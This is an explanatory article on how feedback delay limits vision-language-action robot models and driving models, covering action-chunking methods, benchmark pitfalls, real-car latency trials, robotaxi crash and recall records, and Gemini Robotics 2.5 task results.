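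A whack-a-mole test shows that alignment can indirectly help a robot react. With ordinary switching, the arm hit about two targets in 30 seconds when it replanned every six commands and about seven when it replanned every ten. Frequent replanning should help with targets that appear suddenly, but the harm from mismatched chunks apparently outweighed the benefit of fresh images. With real-time chunking, the arm hit about ten at either setting. Alignment makes frequent replanning usable, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing the early commands to match also makes a robot less reactive when the scene changes fast.

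### Updating the robot's own position

By the time a new chunk takes over, both the mug and the hand may have moved since the camera took the picture. The robot has not yet measured the mug's movement, but it can calculate the hand's movement because it has already chosen the hand's commands. *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation instead of smoothing. If two commands remain before the new chunk takes over, VLASH adds them to the hand's current position and gives the model the result with the current image.

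This doesn't work with an unchanged model. Tang and colleagues found that current VLAs make little use of the joint positions, probably because the image usually contains enough information to predict the recorded action. They therefore fine-tuned the model on examples that combine the same image with different later positions and the actions that followed each one. Since the image doesn't change, the model can fit the data only by using the position. Putting five of these examples in one input, with a single copy of the image, makes the input 31% longer than it would be with one example.

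VLASH adds nothing to the run time, and Tang and colleagues report reactions up to 11.8 times as fast as with pauses between chunks. An earlier version of their abstract gave 17.4 times, and MIT EECS's *Making robots faster by helping them think ahead* gives more than 30. Such ratios depend heavily on the robot chosen for comparison. For example, if a robot pauses between chunks, carries out one second of movement per chunk and has a latency of 50 milliseconds, its slowest reaction takes 1.1 seconds by the formulas in the third section. Continuous replanning cuts this to 0.1 seconds, 11 times as fast, even without VLASH. VLASH contributes accuracy, because a robot that replans continuously without it acts on the wrong hand position. In simulation, its success rate was up to 30.5% higher than with plain asynchronous execution.

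With VLASH, π0.5 played table tennis rallies with a person, which the same model couldn't do when it paused. Merging several small commands into one larger one also made the arm move 1.5 to 2 times as fast, with a small loss of accuracy. But the model still works from an old image, so if the ball clips the net after the image is taken, VLASH gives the model the correct position for the hand but not for the ball. VLASH did worse than DynamicVLA in the real-robot trials described in the fourth section.

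*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared VLASH with two forms of real-time chunking and with A2C2, which adds a small network to correct each command. No method was best in every condition. If developers can't retrain the model and the delay is short, the original form of real-time chunking is a sensible choice. A version trained to continue a fixed set of commands adds almost no overhead and works well with short chunks. With the small model SmolVLA, chunks of 50 commands and long delays, both forms performed much worse because the fixed part took up more of each chunk. VLASH still performed well, but the test gave it the robot's true future position, which a real robot can only estimate. A2C2 performed best at high delay.

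### A fast corrector for a slow plan

A2C2 does well because the small network can respond to images that arrive after the large model has started its run. *Catch Me If You Can* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea further with VLA-Feedback, which divides the denoising between two networks. The large network, Nvidia's GR00T, runs once for every chunk of 16 commands and stops one denoising step before the end. At ten commands a second, a chunk lasts 1.6 seconds. Before each command, a small network uses the newest wrist-camera image to carry out the last denoising step for that command.

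The small network has about 12 million parameters, compared with 3 billion in GR00T, and runs in 2 milliseconds. The average time between an event and the first command that can respond to it falls from 880 milliseconds to 52 in simulation, by Ji and colleagues' formula. A real robot is slower because of its equipment. The path from camera to motor takes 71 milliseconds, 62 of them in the camera, so a faster camera would shorten the path on this robot far more than a faster model would.

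VLA-Feedback raised average success on three simulated tasks with moving targets from 27.5% to 85%. It made almost no difference on LIBERO's static tasks, where both versions succeeded more than 90% of the time. On a real arm, it raised average success from 53.3% to 73% across three tasks, with 20 trials each: picking up a piece of bread, catching a rolling can and dropping a drink into a moving cup. Most of that gain came from the two tasks with moving targets. Success with moving targets fell sharply when the small network received no images or ran less often.

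The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit. The GR00T baseline carried out all 16 commands without using a new picture. GR00T takes 80 milliseconds to run on the researchers' computer, less than the 100 milliseconds between commands, so the robot could have rerun the whole model for every command. Rerunning might have made the arm waver between plans, but Ji and colleagues didn't test it, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires a second network. The method also helped π0 less, raising its average on the same tasks from 41.7% to 57.5%.

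A further test shows the limits of correcting a plan. In training, the cup always moved at 5 centimetres a second. Ji and colleagues then tested faster speeds, with 40 simulated trials at each.

| Speed of the cup | GR00T | VLA-Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 cm/s (as in training) | 15% | 100% |
| 5.5 cm/s | 5% | 92.5% |
| 6.0 cm/s | 5% | 85% |
| 6.5 cm/s | 0% | 57.5% |
| 7.0 cm/s | 0% | 5% |

Slow reactions can't explain this collapse. The robot gets feedback ten times a second, and a cup moving at 7 centimetres a second travels only 7 millimetres between corrections. That speed is only 40% above the training speed, but over a 1.6-second chunk it takes the cup 3.2 centimetres further. Ji and colleagues warn that a single denoising step may not be able to recover when the slow plan is far from a valid one, which fits the result. The small network's training also included no faster cups, and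 the test doesn't separate these two possible causes.

### What the fast loop has to measure

*TIDAL* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides GR00T differently. The backbone, which interprets the image and the instruction, runs once every 16 commands. The action module reuses the backbone's features to produce a new chunk every four commands, in one denoising step instead of four. At 50 commands a second and with run times for a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough for a robot to carry, the robot gets a new chunk about nine times a second instead of 2.4.

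In the meantime, the backbone's image becomes outdated. Sun and colleagues trained the action module on old images paired with newer joint positions, much as in VLASH. They also added a small network that compares the current camera frame with one from four frames earlier and passes on any motion it detects. In a simulated task, the robot had to pick up an object moving at 4 to 6 centimetres a second, put it in a drawer and close the drawer. The two changes had very different effects on the easier half of this task.

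| Version | New chunks per second | Motion network | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.4 | no | 31% |
| Faster loop only | about 9 | no | 33% |
| Motion network only | 2.4 | yes | 44% |
| TIDAL | about 9 | yes | 61% |

Without the motion network, running the loop four times as often added two points, which is probably no more than chance. The fast loop then receives new joint positions but no new information about the object, so it is closed around the arm but open with respect to the target, like the joint loop in the first section. With the motion network, the same increase in speed added 17 points.

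These figures come from a simulator that pauses during computation. When objects kept moving during computation, TIDAL's success fell from 61% to 30%, and the baseline's from 31% to 9%. TIDAL also lowered success on static tasks from 59% to 51%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the backbone's original training, which suits the standard way of running the model, and to their design being harder to train. They tested the system only in simulation.

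One of their measurements supports the idea of a slow planner. On one static task, they had the robot reuse the same backbone features for longer and longer. Success was 72% with the normal refresh every 16 commands and still 60% with a refresh every 44, which is nearly a second of movement. It then dropped unevenly, to 20% at 88. Information about which object to handle and what to do with it stays valid much longer than information about where the hand is, at least when nobody moves the objects.

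Some companies build the division between a slow and a fast network into the robot from the start, as Figure does with Helix. T-Rex has a similar division, with touch readings as the fast input. Black and colleagues note that such designs need their own training method and limit the size of the fast network. Ji and colleagues write that a very small fast network may be unable to produce varied, precise movements, but a more capable one is slower and has to produce chunks of actions again.

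Ji and colleagues' test of FiS-VLA, an openly available model with a slow and a fast part, was inconclusive. The model dropped the ball into the moving cup in 80% of trials, compared with 15% for GR00T. But it never picked up a toy moving along a line, and it succeeded on only about half of LIBERO's static tasks. Their graphics card had too little memory to train all of FiS-VLA, so they left its vision network unchanged, which may have hurt its results.

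A fast network can correct only for changes it can recognise. It can steer the hand after a mug that someone moves, but if someone swaps the mug for a wine glass that needs a different grip, the robot may have to wait for the large network to interpret the new scene. Helix's large model runs 7 to 9 times a second, so this takes at least 0.1 seconds, which is usually acceptable for choosing a grip.

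### Aiming at where the object will be

A robot can also make up for delay by prediction. *Overcoming Dynamics-Blindness* does this without retraining the model, using the correction mentioned in the fourth section. The correction needs the object's velocity and splits it into a part along the hand's planned direction and a part across it. For the part along the plan, it multiplies the hand's speed by

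1 + (object's speed × cos θ) / (hand's planned speed)

where θ is the angle between the two directions. Suppose the hand moves 10 millimetres per command and the object moves 5 millimetres per command at 60 degrees to the hand's path. The object then gains 2.5 millimetres on the hand with each command, so the factor is 1.25. The object also moves 4.3 millimetres sideways per command, and the method adds most of that to each of the hand's movements. For a stationary object, the factor is 1 and the sideways addition is zero, so the correction leaves the model's commands unchanged.

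With the true velocity from the simulator, average success on moving objects rose by 16 to 29 percentage points for the four models tested. Most of the gain remained when the researchers added errors typical of depth cameras and visual trackers. The correction also helped with objects that changed direction at random, raising π0.5's success rate from 54% to 74%. If the measured direction keeps changing, the method has the robot carry out less of each chunk. When objects jumped to a new place, π0.5 lost 7 points and the other models gained 1 to 9, but with 100 trials per setting, all of these changes could be due to chance.

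The method has not yet been tested on a real robot, where the velocity would have to come from a tracker with its own delay. The tracker would also have to follow the right object, which is easy when only one object in the scene is moving. In a kitchen with several moving objects, the system would have to work out which one the instruction refers to, and that requires the large model again.

World-action models build prediction into the large model. Nvidia's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines a VLA as starting from a model trained on images and text, and a world-action model as starting from one trained on video and learning to predict both how the scene will change and what the robot should do. This could help with moving objects, since video contains much more motion than most robot demonstrations. After a failure, developers can also check the predicted frames to see whether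 the forecast or the action was wrong.

Forecasting images takes much more computing than producing a few dozen commands. Nvidia's *What Is a World Action Model?* says this limits how well a robot can respond to change, and that early models took several seconds per run. Newer ones are faster. Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs* reports that the company's 4-billion-parameter version runs on a Jetson Thor at a control frequency of 15 hertz, while the 16-billion-parameter version needs a workstation. The control frequency doesn't show how old the image behind each command is.

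Two recent releases are mainly about generality. Praxis-1, from the video-generation company Runway, has open weights, so developers can run it on their own hardware and avoid network delay. Runway says that pretraining on video gives the model a head start on a new robot. Dream-1, which the start-up Dream Labs offers over the internet from $3 an hour, controls two-armed robots it was not trained on. Dream Labs' launch post, *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), has clips of robots folding shirts, putting an egg into a carton and hanging up a mug. The clips are good evidence of generality, but they provide almost no evidence about reaction speed, because the objects stay still until the robot touches them and the footage plays at three to eight times normal speed.

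Forecasts that need less computation may be enough for control. In the *Reflex* experiments described in the fourth section, predicting a numerical summary of upcoming images helped a lot and added almost nothing to the run time. The MIT group behind VLASH plans to combine it with a world model, so that the robot would estimate the future scene as well as its own future position. But even a realistic video forecast can't include a nudge that comes after the last camera image. *Overcoming Dynamics-Blindness* adds that forecasts can introduce errors of their own, and that the time needed to produce them reduces their benefit.

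### Noticing a failed grasp

When a robot fails to grasp a mug, it often continues with the rest of the action chunk, moving its empty gripper to the shelf and opening it there. A simple check can supply the missing feedback. *Assessment and Failure Recovery in Remote Vision-Language-Action Deployment*, a thesis from the University of Gothenburg, describes a monitor called FAR (Failure-Aware Recovery) for robots whose model runs on a remote server.

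FAR compares what the gripper should be doing with what it is doing. If the queued commands require it to hold an object, but the motor load and finger position show that the fingers have closed on nothing, FAR registers an empty grasp. It detects a slipping object from the same signals. In either case, it deletes the remaining commands, makes a short recovery movement and requests a new chunk from the robot's new position. FAR needs no extra sensors, no retraining and almost no extra time, since the gripper already reports these signals.

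To test FAR, a person followed a script to interfere with the robot so that its gripper closed on nothing. FAR raised success from 32% to 100% for π0.5 and from 40% to 82% for SmolVLA. Both models could clearly pick up the object on another attempt but had lacked a prompt to try again. Without interference, FAR also improved success on most of LIBERO's groups of tasks, and the robot usually finished sooner.

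The 100% is a best case, because the script always produced the kind of failure that FAR detects. The gripper signals would look normal if the robot picked up the wrong mug, or the right one by a handle about to break. FAR also responds only after the grasp has failed. If the robot misses a mug on a table, it loses a few seconds, but if a glass has already slipped from its fingers, a new chunk comes too late.

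## Does self-driving show the same limits?

Driving is a dynamic task, and some cars now have large models that plan from camera images much as VLAs do for robot arms. It is hard to tell from their published scores whether delay limits these models, because the most common tests can't detect its effects.

In open-loop evaluation, the model plans a path from sensor recordings of a human drive, and the score measures how far that path is from the one the person took. The next image comes from the recording, whatever the model planned. In closed-loop evaluation, the model drives the car, usually in a simulator, and its mistakes change what it sees next. The car can drift out of its lane, get stuck or hit something.

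### Good scores without seeing the road

nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives, was for years the standard open-loop test. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a small network on the car's past path, speed and similar readings, with no camera or lidar input. Its average distance from the human path was about 20% lower than that of models that could see.

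The past path came from a human driver, so it may have revealed the path the network had to predict. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, therefore removed it and kept only speed, acceleration, turning and the navigation command. The blind network was still only 0.35 metres off on average, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 0.46 for UniAD, which both use cameras. It did so well because 73.9% of the nuScenes data is driving straight ahead, where carrying on as before is nearly always right. When the researchers fed VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but its plans barely got worse. But the blind network's paths crossed the kerb more often than UniAD's (2.9% against 1.6%), which the usual scores didn't measure.

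Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared the two kinds of score directly. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving, which gives planners the exact positions of lanes and other cars. One planner was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than twenty years old that follows the middle of a lane and sets the car's acceleration to

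a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s\* the safe gap. The engineer chooses the constants a and δ. On a clear road the last term is close to zero, so the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. When the gap shrinks to s\*, the last term equals 1 and the car stops accelerating. The formula is a plain feedback controller, with the gap measured again at every step.

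| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | 38 | 76 |
| PDM-Open: a small network that receives the lane's centre line and the car's recent movement | 86 | 50 |
| PDM-Closed: simulates 15 variants of IDM and picks the best | 42 | 93 |
| PDM-Hybrid: PDM-Closed for the first two seconds, with a learned correction after that | 84 | 93 |

Open-loop and closed-loop scores were negatively correlated across planners. IDM scores badly in open loop partly because it may choose a different lane from the human driver, which is usually harmless. PDM-Open copies the driver's choices well, but when it drives, its small errors compound and the car can leave the road. The hybrid does well on both scores because the simulated car's steering uses only the first two seconds of the plan, while the open-loop score covers eight.

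*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the nuPlan benchmark, reports the same split between learned planners and rules. It cautions that the simulated traffic also follows IDM, which may give IDM an unfair advantage. That can't explain much of Dauner and colleagues' result, since IDM scored 76 when the other cars repeated their recorded movements and 77 when they reacted. Replaying the human's own drive scored 94 with recorded traffic but 80 with reactive traffic, because a replay is open-loop control and can't respond when other drivers do something new.

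Open-loop scores are more informative when the recorded scenes are varied. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the blind network of Zhai and colleagues had both the largest open-loop error and the lowest closed-loop success rate, 1%.

### Scores in 2026

The most popular open-loop test is now NAVSIM, which simulates the planned path for four seconds and scores its safety, progress and comfort from 0 to 100. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan et al., 2026) reports scores of 20.7 for a car that keeps its current velocity, 65.5 for a blind network and 91.2 for the best model with cameras. NAVSIM therefore fixes the worst fault of nuScenes. But the model plans only once per scene, so the test still can't show whether it would correct its own mistakes.

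The best NAVSIM scores are also too close together to rank the models reliably. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared ten families of driving VLA under the same conditions. Only 0.83 points separated the five best earlier methods. Some papers let a model produce several paths and report the one that scores best against the correct answer, which alone added 0.90 to 1.34 points. Simulated snow on the cameras reversed the order of 17 of 55 model pairs.

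Bench2Drive tests driving models in closed loop on 220 routes in the CARLA simulator, concentrating on difficult situations such as emergency braking and giving way. VLAs such as UniDriveVLA and MindDrive have reported driving scores of about 78 out of 100. According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), AutoVLA succeeds on 57.7% of the routes. *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Hello Robotaxi that has a driving score of 80.3 and succeeds on 56.4% of the routes. Even the strongest of these models fail on more than 40% of the routes, though ordinary streets have fewer difficult situations.

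Like the robot simulators in the fourth section, the standard Bench2Drive procedure pauses the simulated traffic while the model computes. UniDrive-WM scores 79.3 with 2.5 seconds per decision, and SWIFT scores one point higher with 110 milliseconds.

### What happens when the car doesn't wait

Huang and colleagues gave SimLingo, one of the leading models on Bench2Drive, a deadline of half a second, shorter than its latency. Whenever a plan was late, the simulated car kept carrying out the last command, and it collided on 80% to 90% of the routes. In another test, they froze the camera images for up to one or three seconds at random moments while the model kept replanning from the car's current speed and position. Collisions stayed close to the normal rate.

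The conclusion that a driving system can tolerate an old image but not an old command is less well supported for images, because a randomly timed image freeze rarely coincides with a child stepping into the road. Fresh readings of the car's own position keep it in its lane, but they contain no information about the child.

SWIFT gives some evidence of how much fresh images help. A video model with 2 billion parameters summarises the scene once a second on one graphics card, so the summary is between 1.0 and 1.9 seconds old. A smaller network on a second card combines it with the newest images ten times a second. When Wang and colleagues blocked the newest images, success in emergency braking fell from 88% to 62%, and overall success fell by 17 percentage points. The network always received these images in training, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the summary's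 age.

*Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) changes only the control rate of its baseline, LMDrive. LMDrive's 7-billion-parameter language model is too slow for the simulator's 20 steps a second, so LMDrive runs it on every second step and repeats the last command in between. The paper adds a small network that reads the language model's stored results together with the current image.

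Running that network on every step instead of every second one raised route completion from 82% to 94% and cut red-light violations by a third. The overall driving score didn't improve, and there was only one run at the lower rate. The new system followed the route much better than the original LMDrive, but it collided with vehicles more than three times as often per kilometre (11.2 against 3.2).

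Huang and colleagues also tested models on a real car, with a safety driver, on a 143-metre route with one right turn. The car drove at no more than 4 metres per second, and a controller steered it along the latest plan, correcting its course every 10 milliseconds. LTF is an older network with three cameras and no language model, and it is much smaller than the other models in the table.

| Model | NAVSIM score | Median age of the plan | Trips completed |
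|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.1 | 0.80 s | 5 of 5 |
| LTF, plans held back 0.5 s | | 1.59 s | 3 of 3 |
| LTF, plans held back 1.0 s | | 2.34 s | 3 of 3 |
| LTF, plans held back 2.0 s | | 3.88 s | 0 of 2 |
| LTF, side cameras blacked out | | 0.82 s | 0 of 2 |
| LTF, fine-tuned on local drives | | 0.83 s | 0 of 2 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 90.3 | 1.48 s | 4 of 5 |
| ReCogDrive | 90.4 | | 0 of 5 |
| DriveVA | 91.2 | | 0 of 5 |

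The two models with the highest NAVSIM scores, ReCogDrive and DriveVA, never completed a trip. Both missed the researchers' deadline of 1.2 seconds from image to plan, but delay probably doesn't explain all ten failures. ReCogDrive missed the deadline by only 4 milliseconds. DriveVA's plans were based on images 2.26 seconds old, but LTF completed three out of three trips with plans about that old. Fine-tuning lowered LTF's error on recorded local drives, but the fine-tuned version drifted out of its lane on both of its trips on a real road.

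As with the robot arms in the third section, the model accounted for only part of the delay. DriveVA took 1.03 seconds to compute a plan, but 1.50 seconds passed between the camera image and the finished plan, because the car's computer also had to convert and pass on the images.

### Distance at speed

The driving in these trials was slow, and the harm from a delay depends on speed. At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), a car travels 3 metres in 100 milliseconds and 15 metres in 500. LTF coped with plans 2.34 seconds old at speeds of up to 4 metres per second, at which the car covers about 9 metres in that time. At 30 metres per second, a car covers the same distance in about 0.3 seconds.

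A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, needs 64 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes respond. With a latency of 100 milliseconds it stops in 67 metres, and with 500 milliseconds it stops in 79. If an obstacle appears 67 metres ahead, the car just stops in time with the shorter latency, but with the longer one it hits the obstacle at 13 metres per second, or 47 kilometres an hour. A person who takes 1.5 seconds to start braking needs 109 metres. A fairly slow model can therefore react sooner than a person, but half a second of delay can still cause a serious crash.

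### Large models in the car

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are the best-documented example. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the first version takes in the last four images from each of four cameras and the car's path over the past 1.6 seconds. It writes out its reasoning in words, then uses ten denoising steps to produce a plan for the next 6.4 seconds, made up of 64 pairs of acceleration and steering values.

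By default, the model writes separate reasoning for every path it proposes. Jeon and colleagues made all the paths share one piece of reasoning and removed unnecessary memory copying. Together, these changes cut latency by up to 69% with no meaningful loss in the variety or accuracy of the paths. *TacitVLA* (2026) describes a model that learns from written reasoning but doesn't wait for it when choosing actions. It matched the version that waits, with up to 3.4 times less latency, and scored 52.5% on a closed-loop driving test.

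NVIDIA reported that the first Alpamayo took 99 milliseconds per plan in the company's road tests. Alpamayo 1.5, with 10 billion parameters, took 959 milliseconds on the older graphics card that Huang and colleagues used. In that time, a car at 30 metres per second travels 29 metres. When NVIDIA released the models in January 2026, it presented them mainly as teacher models that car makers can use to train smaller ones to run in the vehicle.

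Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, works in a similar way. The company said in December 2025 that it trains very large models in its data centres and uses them to teach smaller ones that run in the car. One part of the system processes sensor data quickly, while a slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes. Tesla uses a different design. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in October 2025 that a single network turns video from the car's cameras, at 36 frames a second, into steering and acceleration, with no hand-written planner in between. Waymo and Tesla publish much less about latency than NVIDIA does.

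Faster control layers run between a self-driving car's planner and its wheels, including one that follows the planned path. In the simulated tests of *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), this layer is a model predictive controller, which repeatedly calculates the steering and acceleration that will keep the car closest to the path over the next moments. Like the joint loop of a robot arm, it corrects errors in the car's own movement but doesn't respond to the movement of other road users.

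Another layer checks the plan. Waymo's cars validate each path before they follow it, and NVIDIA's system for production cars runs a conventional safety program alongside the learned one. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes several types of safety filter, which change or override a planned action when it would break a condition, such as a minimum distance to another vehicle. Such a filter can be fast because it checks only specific conditions, but engineers must have written those conditions down, and the filter can apply them only to things the sensors have detected.

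### The record on public roads

Waymo has by far the most driverless mileage. According to company figures in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026 than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. Waymo estimates that this amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). That would mean about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had roughly 1,030.

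Waymo chooses the human benchmark in these comparisons, but other studies also find that its cars crash less often than human drivers. A peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles, found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, independently compared crash rates over about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception.

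Such figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do on the roads where they operate, but much weaker evidence about deaths. US traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have caused only about three deaths over Waymo's distance. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software changes constantly, so results from older miles may not apply to the current system. Empty cars may also make the injury figures look slightly better. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its miles with no passenger who could be hurt.

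Regulators have acted on specific behaviours rather than on crash rates. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 six days earlier, and another had tried to get around police cars slowing traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It has paused driverless freeway rides in all its cities, as it did in May after similar incidents.

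In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall in the form of a software update because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Reports of such incidents continued, and according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), federal regulators are now investigating whether the update worked. The investigation covers nearly 2,900 cars.

Tesla's record is much shorter. The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, launched commercially in Austin on September 3, 2026, and the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, opened an audit the same day of how Tesla had certified the car's safety (NHTSA, 2026). The Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months (Loynds, 2026: *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of them happened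 in driverless service at about 8 kilometres an hour or less, and that the two with injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver on board. Without the number of miles driven, these crashes can't show whether the Cybercab is safer or more dangerous than a human driver.

A second NHTSA (2026) file, from October, covers a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast in active school zones. The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) instead covers the driver-assistance systems in Tesla's ordinary cars, which a person is supposed to supervise. The federal records on those crashes are partly redacted, so the public can't tell what role the software played.

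People also help these cars remotely. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars. They respond to the cars' requests for help with confusing scenes but don't steer, so the fast feedback loop still runs on board. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the pseudonymous analyst Motorhead (2026) finds five interventions by remote operators in Tesla's federal crash reports.

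### Late reactions and misread scenes

Few of Waymo's known problems look like slow feedback. A construction closure or a stopped school bus stays in view for several seconds, and half a second of latency is a small part of that time. A car that drives smoothly into a closed lane is following its path well but has chosen the wrong path. If the petition is right, a robotaxi that holds a steady 60 kilometres an hour past a school is making a similar mistake in its choice of speed. Neither company has published a technical account of these incidents, so this is an inference from what happened.

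*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested whether four general-purpose models could drive a real Toyota Corolla along a 127-metre course marked with cones. Each model requested a camera image, then chose a steering level, a speed and a duration, and the car could keep moving while the model computed its next command. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command. A person could drive the same course in well under a minute. The next best model, Claude Fable 5.1, covered 45% of the course on its best attempt.

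8 of the 11 attempts failed at the first turn because the model misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on. Latency also mattered, since GPT-6 Astra's car typically travelled about 4 metres between the image the model saw and the moment its command took effect. But the car often stood still during the 22 seconds Claude Fable 5.1 typically took to choose a command, which gave the model enough time, and it still misread the cones and failed at the first turn in its first two attempts.

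The effects of slow feedback are clearest when other traffic leaves little time to react. In an example from *RT-VLA* (2026), SimLingo tries to pull out of a parking space, and many cars pass before it finds a safe way to merge. A smaller, faster model trained to imitate it merges sooner. Other examples are SimLingo's collisions under the half-second deadline and the loss of emergency braking in SWIFT without fresh images.

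### Why driving has gone further than handling objects

Waymo provides more than half a million driverless rides a week, and no robot hand does household work at a similar scale. One reason is that driving needs few controls. Alpamayo's plan has two numbers for each tenth of a second, acceleration and steering, while the T-Rex robot in the fifth section must control two arms and two hands with 22 joints each.

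Driving also requires a car to touch nothing but the road. Cameras, radar and lidar can measure nearly everything the car needs to know, and engineers understood tyre grip long before anyone trained a network to drive. A robot hand has to touch objects, and much of the information it needs is available only during contact.

Driving also leaves more room for error than dexterous manipulation. A car 2 metres wide in a 3.6-metre lane has 80 centimetres to spare on each side, while the peg in the ViTacFormer experiment had half a millimetre of clearance. If the car points one degree off course at 30 metres per second, it drifts sideways at about half a metre per second, so it moves 26 centimetres if the controller corrects it half a second late. When the software's confidence is low, the car can usually slow down or stop, which gives a slow model more time, though stopping on a freeway is dangerous.

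Driving data is much easier to collect than robot data, because people already drive and cameras on their cars can record them without teleoperation. Wang and colleagues trained SWIFT on 10 million driving clips, while T-Rex had 100 hours of robot recordings with touch. More driving data still helps, but the gains are shrinking. Without its path-selection step, SWIFT scored 71.4 on NAVSIM when trained from scratch and 88.5 when it started from a public video model. Adding a million driving clips raised the score to 89.9, and adding ten million raised it to 90.7.

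Finally, a robotaxi company can choose where its cars drive. Waymo opens one city at a time. After the incidents in construction zones, it stopped its driverless freeway rides but kept serving ordinary streets.

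## Is feedback the main thing holding general robot models back?

Driving is ahead of robots' handling of objects for reasons that have little to do with reaction speed. General robot models may likewise be held back by problems that faster feedback wouldn't fix. Researchers and companies have blamed scarce data, poor hands and sensors, weak generalisation and low reliability.

### The best models in late 2026

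Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a VLA for robot arms and humanoids, on November 10, 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and pipetting liquid. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier model, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, also gives results for seven individual tasks.

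| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Brushing rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

These seven tasks aren't typical. If success at most doubled for each type of task, the tasks without published figures must have improved by much less. In July 2026, Parada wrote in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the company was still working on the precision and speed needed for human-level dexterity. By November, Google DeepMind's product page for the new model, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, advertised "human-level dexterity", but folding trousers successfully four times out of ten is well short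 of that.

Slow reactions are an unlikely cause of the earlier model's failures at these tasks, because a toolbox lid stays still while the model computes. The hands are probably not the cause either, because the July model already controlled the same five-fingered hand, on Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid, and the same pair of gripper arms.

DeepMind also tested the new model with Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in sorted containers. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the job while 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96% of the time. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that a few weeks of further training brought large gains and that performance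 dropped only slightly on the real line.

凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that DeepMind didn't disclose how long the task took, how many trials it ran or how fast the line moved. The number of trials determines how precisely we can estimate the success rate. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, the true rate could plausibly be from 80% to 99%, but with 480 successes in 500, the range would be 94% to 97%. Without the line's speed, we can infer little about whether the robots could keep up with it.

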